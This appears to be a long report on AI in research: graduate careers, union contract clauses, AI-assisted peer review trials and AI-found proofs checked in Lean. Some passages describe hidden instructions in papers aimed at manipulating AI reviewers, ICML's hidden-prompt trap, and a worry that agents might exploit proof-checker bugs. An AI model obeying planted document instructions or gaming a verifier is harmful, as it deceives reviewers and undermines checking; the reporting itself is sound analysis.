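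Better data exist on where new graduates go. *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?* (Gross, Shvadron and Zhang, 2026) covers about 226,000 people who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2019 and 2026. The researchers ran the dissertation abstracts through an AI detector and matched graduates to their LinkedIn profiles. Among graduates of the same programme in the same year, those with AI writing detected in their abstracts were less likely to go into academic research and more likely to go into industry.

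This pattern doesn't show that AI closed off academic jobs or that the students who used it were worse trained. A student who has already decided to join a company has less reason to work hard on the writing in a thesis, and so may be more likely to use AI. Students from non-English-speaking countries used AI more, but the pattern was strongest among students from the United States, so language is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

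It is also hard to predict how time savings will affect jobs. In a Google-led survey of more than 600 scientists (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026, *AI in Science*), respondents said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. In a laboratory of six people, that is about 42 hours a week, or one full-time post. The head of the laboratory could use the time to test more ideas or leave the next vacancy empty. The survey supports the first outcome for people who still have jobs, but it could not include people whom laboratories decided not to hire.

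### Separating AI from budget cuts

American science lost many jobs in 2025 for reasons unrelated to AI. The Trump administration cut about 1,300 employees at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and more than 1,000 at NIH, according to R&D World. The administration also froze or ended about 5,300 NIH and NSF grants, and roughly 3,800 of them were still frozen or ended in November. A student who cannot find a post in 2026 may blame AI when the real cause is the loss of the grant that would have funded the post.

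Some research jobs were becoming scarcer before ChatGPT appeared. The Japanese website BioMed Circus reports in *How Will AI Change the Lives of Bio Researchers?* (2026, in Japanese) that the number of postdocs in Japan fell from 15,590 in 2018 to 13,657 in 2021. In the United States, the number of biology postdocs fell by 9% between 2018 and 2022. New PhDs there could expect to earn about $110,000 in industry and $54,000 as a postdoc, and many were choosing industry as a result.

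The Japanese article distinguishes problems that faster work can solve from those it can't. Budgets determine the number of posts, so a postdoc who finishes experiments twice as fast doesn't create a second professorship. AI could still reduce the number of posts if a laboratory head hires one fewer person and spends the money on chemicals.

To measure the effect of AI, researchers could compare job advertisements for data analysts with those for bench scientists at the same universities. A budget cut should reduce both. If advertisements for analysts fell much faster, AI would be a more likely cause, especially if the gap began when capable coding agents arrived.

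The two causes can also combine. Castellacci and colleagues warn that if academics advertise how much of their work AI can do, governments may use this to justify smaller research budgets. They doubt that the total workload is falling, because researchers also have to check what the AI produced. A statistician might then lose their job to a budget cut based on a false belief that AI had reduced the workload.

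### What unions have won

Some American academic unions have tried to write protection into their contracts. In June 2026, the Graduate Teaching Fellows Federation (GTFF), which represents graduate employees at the University of Oregon, made one of the most far-reaching proposals. GTFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* would bar the university from using AI in graduate employees' work, including research, in any way that displaces or replaces them. The other examples below come from an American Federation of Teachers toolkit (AFT, 2026) and Harvard's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence*.

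| University | Status of the text | Work covered | Protection against replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Union proposal, June 2026 | Graduate employees' teaching and research | No use of AI that displaces or replaces them |
| Eastern Illinois | Agreed in 2026 | All posts the union represents | No layoffs or reduced appointments as a direct result of generative AI |
| Brown | In force, 2025 to 2029 | Postdocs' work | None; the university notifies the union of AI policies and discusses them |
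| Harvard | Memo without signatures | Union members' work | None; the university uses AI at its "sole discretion" |
| City University of New York | In force, 2023 to 2027 | Teaching | Every course must have an instructor from the teaching staff |

Harvard rejected the union's proposed language on AI. The memo offers discussion and, where federal labour law requires it, bargaining over the effects. In such bargaining, the employer keeps the decision and negotiates only its consequences, such as retraining or severance pay.

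Most of the agreements that the AFT lists concern teaching or set up a committee to discuss AI. Teaching is easier to protect because a course needs an instructor however good the software is, and a union can insist that the instructor be human. No similar requirement sets how many people a research project needs. The contract for Brown's postdocs, who are researchers, gives them a right to hear about AI policies but no power to block them.

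The Eastern Illinois clause gives more security, but it depends on the words "direct result". A university that lays off an analyst can cite falling enrolment, and the union would have to prove that AI was the real reason. The clause also doesn't cover vacancies. Research posts for students and postdocs last only a few years, so a university could shrink the workforce considerably by not refilling them, without laying anyone off.

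Oregon's proposal would be harder to get around, though a professor who declined to replace a departing student could still argue that no current employee had been displaced. It would also bar supervisors from raising the expected workload because of AI, so a student who saved seven hours a week would keep those hours. Graduate employees could refuse to use AI whenever they could do equivalent work without it, which is true of almost any analysis given enough time.

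The right to refuse is valuable to a doctoral student like Alice, because it lets her insist on learning to write her own code. It is harder to defend on an urgent medical project, where it could delay a result that patients need. The ban on replacement protects Bob's post as firmly as Alice's, but a contract that keeps them in the laboratory does not ensure that they learn. Peiris's criticism applies to both if their supervisor has no time to teach them.

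### Thesis rules that test the student

Universities could protect training more directly by changing what a student has to do for a degree, but when Gross and colleagues searched for AI policies at 146 research-intensive American universities, they found few that explicitly addressed dissertations. They detected AI writing in 29% of the dissertations filed in 2026, while fewer than 5% disclosed any AI use. So at most about one in six of the students whose dissertations had detected AI writing disclosed using AI.

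A ban on AI prose would be a poor remedy. It would fall most heavily on students from non-English-speaking countries, and students could obey it while still handing over most of their thinking to AI. *Generative AI Use in Professional Graduate Thesis Writing* (2026) surveyed 83 people who had written theses for professional degrees, of whom 79 had used AI. Among those users, 62% had used it to develop research questions or claims and 61% to analyse data, but only 34% described it as a tool that wrote for them.

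How students use AI seems to matter more than whether they use it. Castellacci and colleagues describe two experiments by Lehmann and colleagues in which people learning to program learned about the same amount, on average, with or without a language model. But those who asked the model for solutions covered more material and understood less of it, while those who asked for explanations understood more. This suggests that a training requirement should let students ask an AI system to explain an error but have them fix it themselves.

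Sceptics point out that people had similar fears about calculators and spell-checkers, but students still learned to reason and write. Castellacci and colleagues answer that a calculator takes over one narrow procedure, while a language model can take over reading, forming hypotheses and analysis, which make up most of a doctorate.

To test what a student has learned, examiners could add a new problem to the oral defence of the thesis. They might give the student an unfamiliar dataset with a planted mistake, allow an afternoon to work on it without AI, and then discuss what the student found. Questions about the thesis alone would not be enough, because a student could prepare for them with an AI agent. If three examiners spent four hours on each of 20 students a year, a department would need 240 examiner hours a year. A university already invests several years in each student, so it could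 spend this much time on examining them, though a journal could not do the same for each author.

### Counting fewer papers

Hiring and promotion rules affect training too, because students notice what gets people jobs. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise* reports that scientists who adopt AI become research leaders nearly a year and a half earlier than those who don't. The Point's editorial *AI scientists are changing research institutions* observes that nobody has worked out how hiring committees should treat output that AI has inflated. As long as committees count papers, Bob is behaving rationally, because he can publish three in the time Alice takes to publish one.

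Peiris wants committees to value quality over volume. They could read only each candidate's best three papers, which would reduce the reward for volume but not remove it. If Alice has written four papers and Bob has written twelve, Bob can submit his best quarter while Alice must submit nearly everything. The comparison would be fairer if committees also asked each candidate to explain why one of the papers mattered, what went wrong along the way and what they would do next. Peiris proposes a similar standard for publication, under which authors should be able to explain and defend every analysis in a paper, whichever tools they used.

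Such criteria protect people who have learned to do research, but do not reserve any task for them. A committee could still appoint an applicant who used agents for everything, if the applicant understood the work. This is better for accuracy than a ban, because the university gains a scientist who can check an agent's output and keeps the findings that agents produce.

### Job protection under another name

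People who are defending their own professional standing seldom say so. Karamanis recalls a successful colleague who objected to language models at a conference a few years ago. When pressed, the colleague turned out to be afraid of losing his advantage as a fluent writer of papers and grant proposals. He now uses AI agents in his own research and recommends them to others.

A rule can be right even if its supporters benefit from it, so testing the rule is more useful than guessing at motives. One test is whether the rule would still make sense if a person had given the same help. arXiv's penalty for fabricated references passes, because authors there are responsible for a false reference whoever invented it. A requirement that authors can explain their central argument also passes, since it would exclude someone who had hired a ghostwriter too. A ban on AI polishing fails if the journal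 accepts the same corrections from a paid editor.

The test can mislead when machines pose a greater risk than people, as agents do with unreported analyses. It then helps to ask whether the rule would still apply if that risk were removed. The journal *Consumer Economics*, for example, requires people to do the data analysis. Suppose an agent logged every run, the authors published the log, and an independent team reproduced the result. If the journal still rejected the paper because an agent did the analysis, its rule would be protecting human work or skills.

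Protecting researchers' jobs and training may be worthwhile, and both Oregon's graduate union and the international relations journals in IA over AI say openly that this is their aim. Because they are open about it, other people can ask what is given up in return. An Oregon professor could estimate how many experiments the department gives up to keep an analyst, and the union could answer that the analyst is learning to run the next ones. A journal that describes the same protection as a matter of integrity avoids that discussion, and its authors may never learn which correct papers it turned away.

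## Can AI review the papers that AI writes?

A journal has to deal with every paper it receives, whereas a hiring committee can limit its reading by asking each candidate for three papers. The automated system FARS wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. Checking them would take 1,500 hours if three referees each spent five hours on every paper. *AI for Auto-Research*, by Kong, Sun and colleagues, finds this imbalance throughout the research process, because AI systems can often produce plausible work faster than they can show it to be correct.

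Scientists see a similar shift in their own projects. In the Google-led survey by Codreanu and colleagues, about 41% of respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

China Youth Daily reports that submissions to IOP Publishing have risen and the share worth reviewing has fallen. The publisher's editors now spend longer on manuscripts before they approach a reviewer, because they have to check whether the authors are who they claim to be and whether the citations look abnormal.

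The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, as Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. ICML gets some of its reviewers by requiring qualified authors to review. The reviewer pool therefore grows when more authors submit papers, but not when each author uses an AI agent to write more of them.

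### What reviewers may do with AI

Some institutions restrict or forbid reviewers' use of AI. In 2023, NIH barred its grant reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. IOP Publishing does not let reviewers generate their reports with AI. NeurIPS forbids reviewers to share a submission with any language model the conference has not approved.

Others allow limited use of AI in reviewing. Wu Di, a Chinese journal editor, says reviewers may not upload a whole unpublished manuscript to a public model or present an AI's unchecked opinion as their own decision. ICLR lets reviewers use AI if they disclose it and take responsibility for what it produces.

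The detection company Pangram analysed all 75,800 reviews submitted to ICLR 2026 and classed 21% as fully AI-generated, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Detectors often misclassify polished human reviews as AI-generated, so the true figure may be lower. Even at half that rate, AI would have written about 8,000 of the reviews.

Institutions give three main reasons for restricting AI in review: confidentiality, accountability and quality. A manuscript under review is unpublished, and the policy researcher Gao Yandong points out that it may contain patients' records or a company's trade secrets. If a reviewer pastes the manuscript into a public chatbot, the provider may keep it or train a model on it.

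A secure in-house tool would remove most of the confidentiality problem. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) tried AI reviews at its 2026 conference, it used only providers that guaranteed to keep submissions private and not to train on them, according to its *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025). Some authors would still object to a machine reading their work.

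Such a tool does not settle who is accountable. AAAI left every decision to people and made senior committee members responsible for removing harmful content from AI reviews. Journals use the same arrangement for AI-assisted papers, and the weakness in both cases is that a person can put their name to a judgement they did not make.

Quality depends on the model and the task, so an institution has to measure it, which is easier with an in-house tool. NeurIPS designed an experiment for 2026 that randomly assigns reviewers to work without AI, with a chatbot built into the reviewing website, or with the same chatbot and more guidance on using it. Senior reviewers rate the results without knowing which method produced them. The software also logs every exchange with the chatbot, replacing names with random codes.

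### AI reviews for 22,977 papers

The AAAI trial gave one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review in the conference's main track. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), who ran it, describe the results in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. Their system examined each paper in five stages, covering its argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could search the web for earlier work and run code to test the mathematics. It then critiqued and revised its own draft review.

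The system finished all the reviews in under a day, at less than $1 per paper. OpenAI donated the computing power. Each paper still had at least two human reviewers in the first round, and the AI did not give scores or recommendations.

Authors and reviewers returned 5,834 survey forms, each rating one review. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.48 points higher for thoroughness. They also found AI reviews more likely to overemphasize minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. Of those who rated an AI review, 54% found it useful and 20% found it unhelpful.

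Authors were more enthusiastic than reviewers, perhaps because an AI review without a score could not directly get their paper rejected. Responding was also voluntary. The reviewers' answers are more informative about what AI adds. About 47% said the AI raised concerns that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it missed points that a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their view of the paper.

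Biswas and colleagues also tested the system by having a language model plant 783 errors, one at a time, in papers from the previous year's conference. The full system caught 64% of them, while a model given a single instruction to review the paper caught 43%. The full system caught 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of those concerning a paper's significance.

A system with five stages and a self-check missed nearly a quarter of the planted correctness errors, so a clean AI review was weak evidence that a paper had no mistakes. These figures come from 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better.

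### Two sets of rules at ICML

ICML tested a more modest use of AI, as an aid to human reviewers. For 2026, it divided its reviewers between two policies. Under the conservative policy, they could not use language models at all. Under the permissive one, they could use a model to understand the paper, find related work and polish their prose, but not to identify strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions or write the review.

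Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and did so for 29% of main-track papers. The organisers also moved a random 10% of the remaining 16,877 papers to the conservative policy. Kim, Deng and colleagues, who included some of the organisers, then compared the two groups.

ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers reviewed under the conservative policy and 26.5% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average scores were almost identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and the senior reviewers who supervised the process rated them very slightly higher, partly because they were longer.

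The trial suggests that letting reviewers use AI for background help does little harm to decisions and little good. Its results don't cover reviews that an AI system writes alone. The two groups also differed less than their policies did, because many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the conservative policy admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. They often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed.

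*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML caught some reviewers who broke its rules on using language models. The organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They chose the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so an innocent reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both. A person also checked every flagged review.

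The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. ICML deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers because 398 of the reviewers were serving on behalf of those submissions. Being caught this way is much stronger evidence of AI use than a detector's score, but the trap works only on someone who uploads the file to an AI and copies its answer. It caught about 1.5% of the reviews under the conservative policy, far below the rate of AI use that reviewers admitted.

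Agarwal and colleagues state that they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews. They were also not judging the 497 rejected papers, some of which were presumably correct and useful. ICML delayed those findings, and penalised co-authors who may have done nothing wrong, to show that it would enforce an agreement. That may be a reasonable way to maintain trust among reviewers, but it puts integrity ahead of accurate findings.

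Several survey respondents thought the trap was already obsolete because reviewers now know about it. They suggested holding reviewers responsible for bad reviews, whatever tools they used, or giving everyone an approved model with logging. An approved model would help honest reviewers who are unsure of the rules, but it would not stop someone from using another chatbot.

Reviewing also trains researchers. More than a third of the respondents were doctoral students, and some valued reviewing as a way to learn about a subfield. If AI took over the work, students would save time but lose one of the few times they have to judge an unfinished paper.

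### What AI reviewers catch and miss

Agreement with human reviewers is a poor test of an AI reviewer, because human reviewers often disagree with one another. NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) therefore judged individual criticisms instead of verdicts in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, each with published referee reports and a publicly available early draft. Three AI models reviewed the drafts with access to the data, code and supplementary files. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviewers on whether each was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence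 for it.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Weakest human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The models' criticisms were wrong more often than the best human reviewer's, but their correct criticisms mattered more. Only GPT-5.2's advantage over the best human in the last column is statistically significant. The comparison may also favor the models because they could list no more than five criticisms per paper. Human reviewers had no limit and averaged nearly nine, including small corrections that an editor would want but that would not count as significant.

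About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human reviewer had made, and 82% of those were correct. An author would therefore benefit from an AI review even after three good human ones.

The models made mistakes because they misunderstood the conventions of a subfield, lost track of material spread across long supplementary files, and treated small problems as serious ones. Respondents to the AAAI survey complained most often about weak judgement of novelty and importance. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) cites similar evidence that AI reviewers give too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty.

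AI reviews can also be unfair. *Justice in Judgment* (Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) changed only the details about a paper's authors and found that AI reviews consistently favoured prestigious affiliations. A conference can prevent this by hiding the authors' names, but many journals show them to reviewers.

All 82 papers in the *Nature* comparison were good enough to be published eventually, and people had supplied the ideas and data. The study therefore shows that AI can improve a promising paper, but not whether it can recognise a worthless one, which is what an editor who receives many automated submissions most needs. An AI-generated paper may have clear prose, working code and real references, yet rest on experiments that an agent repeated until one succeeded. A human or AI reviewer who sees only the paper cannot detect this.

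### A conference for AI authors

Some researchers favour separate venues for AI-generated papers, with automated review. Jimenez and colleagues mention one such experiment, Parallel arXiv. The best-documented example is Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025 where AI systems were the main authors and initial reviewers. Its organisers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), describe it in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*.

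People could be co-authors, but an AI system had to be the first author and contribute substantially to the planning, the work and the writing. The conference received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored each of the other 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers then accepted 48.

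The three AI reviewers had very different standards. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.3 and Gemini's averaged 4.2. On the 79 papers that people also read, GPT-5's scores differed from the human expert's by 0.9 points on average, and Gemini's by 2.7. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had shown only the results that worked. Because the conference averaged the scores, a paper that got 3 from two reviewers and 6 from the third would still go through.

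Software flagged at least one reference as possibly invented in more than half of the papers. Authors reported that the models overstated their claims, wrote faulty code and struggled to come up with original experiments. Two papers contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and ICML's organisers later used a similar technique to catch human reviewers. Any AI reviewer that reads files from strangers is vulnerable to such instructions.

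Authors reported that AI did almost all the work at every stage for 23% of the submissions, but only 15% of the accepted papers. This suggests that human involvement improved the papers, although the researchers who put in more effort may also have started with better ideas.

No human expert read the 174 papers that the AI reviewers rejected, so nobody knows how many good papers the conference lost. An editor would need to know this before letting AI reject papers without human review. The organisers could have estimated the number with little extra work by sending a random 20 of the rejected papers to experts.

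### Should AI papers have their own venues?

A separate venue saves human reviewers' time. If three people had reviewed each of the 253 papers, the conference would have needed 759 human reviews, but it used 79. Readers also don't have to guess from the wording whether AI wrote a paper.

Labelled papers are also useful for research. Agents4Science published its submissions, reviews and authors' checklists. *Science or Slop?* (2026), a study of low-quality AI-generated papers, paired 247 of the submissions with accepted papers written by people. Such a comparison is much harder in ordinary journals, where most authors who use AI do not disclose it.

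The main drawback is that correct results may go unread. A biologist looking for drug targets is unlikely to search a venue where half the papers may cite works that do not exist, so a sound result there could go unnoticed for years. This is a serious loss for anyone who wants as many accurate findings as possible.

Authors can also evade the label. Someone with a strong AI-generated paper has good reason to send it to an ordinary journal and say little about AI's role in it. The separate venue then receives mostly papers that their authors expected other journals to reject. Its reputation falls, which gives authors with strong papers even more reason to avoid it.

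Mainstream venues would still have to look for unlabelled AI papers. The NeurIPS track for opinion papers requires people to have written a substantial part of each one. In 2026 its organisers asked for evidence of substantial human involvement in 123 submissions, 12.7% of the total. Submissions without it risked rejection. Such checks take up some of the time that separation was supposed to save. Joint work by people and a model, such as the primitive-sets paper, is also hard to classify.

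A separate venue therefore makes more sense as a first stage than as a permanent one. If an independent team reproduced a paper's result and a named person could explain the work, an ordinary journal could consider the paper on the same terms as any other. Authors would then have a reason to use the label honestly, because it would not permanently keep good results out of ordinary journals.

### When the writer and the reviewer make the same mistakes

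At Agents4Science, models from the same companies wrote and reviewed the papers. OpenAI's models contributed to 62.5% of the accepted papers, and Google's and Anthropic's to about a third each. Models trained on similar data may overlook similar errors, which would make a second model's review less useful than it seems.

Suppose each AI reviewer misses the serious flaw in 30% of flawed papers. If two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, 9% of flawed papers (0.3 × 0.3) will get past both. If the reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, the share will be higher, because the second will miss more than 30% of the flaws that the first missed.

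| How the two reviewers' mistakes are related | Flawed papers that pass the first | Caught by the second | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 300 | 210 | 90 |
| The second misses 60% of what the first missed | 300 | 120 | 180 |
| Identical | 300 | 0 | 300 |

In the middle row, each reviewer alone is as good as before, but the journal publishes twice as many flawed papers. An editor who assumed the two reviews were independent would greatly overestimate how well the journal had checked its papers.

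Nobody has measured the 60%, but indirect evidence suggests that AI reviewers make similar judgments. When Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper, 21% of the pairs from two AI models made the same point about the same thing, compared with 3% of the pairs from two people. Part of this gap must come from the five-item limit, since two short lists of major problems are more likely to match than two long lists that include minor ones. The study also measured how often reviewers noticed the same problems, which is only a clue to how often they would miss the same ones.

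The problem is worse when the author has already used a similar model. ICML reports that Google's Paper Assistant Tool gave authors private feedback on about 4,500 papers before the 2026 deadline, usually within half an hour. This is a good use of AI review, because it makes authors do more of the checking and leaves the decision to people. But once an author has fixed everything the tool can find, running it again during review will catch very few of the errors that remain.

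For the same reason, planted errors may make AI reviewers look better than they would be on AI-generated papers. Planted errors are inserted into a finished paper, so its author never had a chance to notice them, whereas an AI scientist has often checked its own draft several times.

AI models with shared blind spots can still catch some of each other's errors. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the main agent caught its helpers' false results, but it was able to inspect their work. A reviewer with only a PDF can't do that. Access to the evidence may matter as much as the choice of reviewing model.

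Journals could reduce the risk by using both human and AI reviewers. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that an AI reviewer overlapped with a human one only slightly more than two humans did, so a panel of three people would lose little variety if a model replaced one of them, but much more if models replaced all three. The study's three models together raised fewer than half of the specific criticisms that human reviewers had made.

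Journals can also use checks that don't depend on a language model's judgment. They can rerun a paper's code, look up its references in a database, or have a laboratory repeat the experiment. These checks can expose errors that every language model would miss. In mathematics, Lean provides the most complete check of this kind.

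## What changes when an AI company's model gets a correct result?

Once Lean accepts a proof, there is very little reason to doubt the result. Mathematics therefore shows what people still disagree about when accuracy is no longer in question. In 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic solved some of the field's most famous problems. Mathematicians went on arguing about whether anyone understood the proofs, who deserved credit and how the companies should have released them.

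### What Lean checks

A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. The proof ultimately rests on axioms, which are assumptions accepted without proof. Lean has three standard axioms and can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so readers can see whether the author has added another.

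The kernel can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike in these bugs in 2026, after AI models became very good at finding software errors. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner has not seen one try this unless asked to. Programmers have now written 36 checkers, and a false proof would have to pass every one run on it. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

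None of these programs can check whether the statement is the one the author meant. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. An obvious way to write it in Lean is wrong because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

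Nobody could prove that version, so people would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but defines "prime" so that every odd number counts. The statement becomes trivial, since any even number is 1 plus an odd number, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

An expert would spot that error in seconds, but some statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem in algebra. The definitions its statement rests on take up about 5,600 lines, and the Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them.

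The code may also prove something other than the theorem in the paper. When OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts in October, 290 theorems came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had not said otherwise, but a reader who sees that a paper comes with Lean code could easily assume that a computer has checked the main claim.

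### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is in effect the claim that prime numbers stray as little as possible from their expected frequency. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take 590 days to read at one line a second for eight hours a day.

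By the next day, mathematicians had confirmed that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers, including con-leche, then accepted the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that similar checks on his university's servers also found no errors.

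Understanding the proof is taking longer. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge, who steered the approach, as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He released no conventional paper but plans to write one as he comes to understand the argument. By 22 November, Rubinstein had used three AI systems to help draft a 265-page guide for human readers. It derives the hypothesis from thirteen other statements, none of which it fully proves.

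That was only two days after the release, so it doesn't show that the proof will stay obscure. On 25 November a 76,000-line version appeared, less than 0.5% of the original length, and it also passed Rubinstein's checks. Still, mathematicians used to become sure of a proof by understanding it, and here they were sure before anyone could explain the whole argument.

### Two more results, published differently

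On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn in all directions. The company's models found the proof on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day. OpenAI published both and described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026).

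The third result came from outside the companies. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total length or cost that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable that will join a group of towns. For decades, computer scientists had wanted a method that finds one without random choices, in time proportional to the number of links. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted such a method on 23 November in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026).

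They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company had released publicly that month. The three said their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the argument.

| | Riemann hypothesis | Local smoothing | Minimum spanning tree |
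|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the main ideas | Alpöge and Claude | OpenAI's models | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| First publication | Lean code with a short announcement | AI-generated manuscript and Lean code | Paper by three people |
| Who answers for it | Alpöge | OpenAI | The three authors |
| Who explains it | Alpöge plans to, and others have started | Outside researchers | The three authors |

The minimum spanning tree paper fits existing practice best. Its authors take responsibility for it, as journals require, and tell readers plainly that the ideas came from a model. A hiring committee can credit them for recognising and explaining a major result without mistaking them for its inventors. They could present the result this way because they had access to the model and could choose how to publish.

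Credit is harder to assign when several people use the same system. Hall reported in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that in July, a doctoral student at MIT and two cryptographers in California used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in different ways on one problem, and both efforts produced proofs. People who reach the same theorem independently normally share the credit. If a model supplied the central idea to both, neither discovered it in the usual sense, and the second proof is weaker evidence that the first is right than an independent proof would be.

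### What the Leiden Declaration asks for

Mathematicians had begun to set out their worries before any of these three proofs. On 2 June 2026, a working group of 16 researchers published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a conference in the Netherlands the previous September. The group values proofs for making conclusions certain and for showing why they are true. It also holds that named people should answer for results, and that nobody should need a company's private knowledge or equipment to understand an argument. It sees five threats:

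1. AI systems can produce wrong arguments that look like proofs. Formal proofs can also mislead if the code does not match the mathematics that people meant.
2. Models often fail to cite the human work they draw on, and companies have built many of them on data they obtained by exploiting licences or violating copyright.
3. Universities and funders may reward the use of AI for its own sake. This would disadvantage researchers who lack access to it or object to the companies that control it.
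4. Companies announce results in press releases or blog posts, often without the information other mathematicians need to evaluate them.
5. Mathematicians may turn to problems because AI can solve them, and not because experts consider them important.

The recommendations for individual mathematicians resemble many journals' rules. Authors should disclose their tools, take full responsibility for correctness, and work hard to find the sources of AI-generated ideas. If they cannot find a source, they should say so in the paper. They should also consider whether a smaller or non-proprietary tool would do, even if it means waiting longer for a result.

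The group asks mathematical societies to take the lead in setting rules for journals and reviewers. These rules might require a human explanation of central arguments that AI produced. The group wants societies and funders to insist on peer-reviewed publication and to support public laboratories that don't depend on industry. It also wants governments to strengthen authors' legal rights, regulate AI companies and pay for public computing. It says companies that work with mathematicians should follow the same standards as everyone else and let their staff speak openly about company policy.

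The International Mathematical Union (IMU) endorsed the declaration, and 2,616 people had signed it by 19 June. According to The Next Web's *The world's mathematicians just issued a formal declaration*, the signatories included Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

The declaration has no penalties, no complaints procedure and nobody to monitor compliance. Journals could make disclosure compulsory and funders could refuse grants, but only by adopting their own rules. The working group is most worried about AI companies, but it has the least power over them because, as it admits, mathematicians have no recognised role in their decisions.

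The text is also a compromise. Michael Harris, one of the drafters, wrote on his blog Silicon Reckoner that the group's relations to AI were "extremely varied". Another, Rodrigo Ochigame, told Gizmodo that they published only after reaching full consensus. This helps explain why an enthusiast and a sceptic could both sign it, and why it leaves individuals to decide which tools to use.

### What mathematicians who use AI reply

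Some mathematicians see AI as a remedy for unreliable proofs. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes how he uses AI to verify his own papers and gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading model can follow. The model translates the paper into Lean, which rejects proofs with missing steps. If an author proves a lemma for numbers above 2 and later applies it to 2, a referee may overlook the error, but Lean will reject it.

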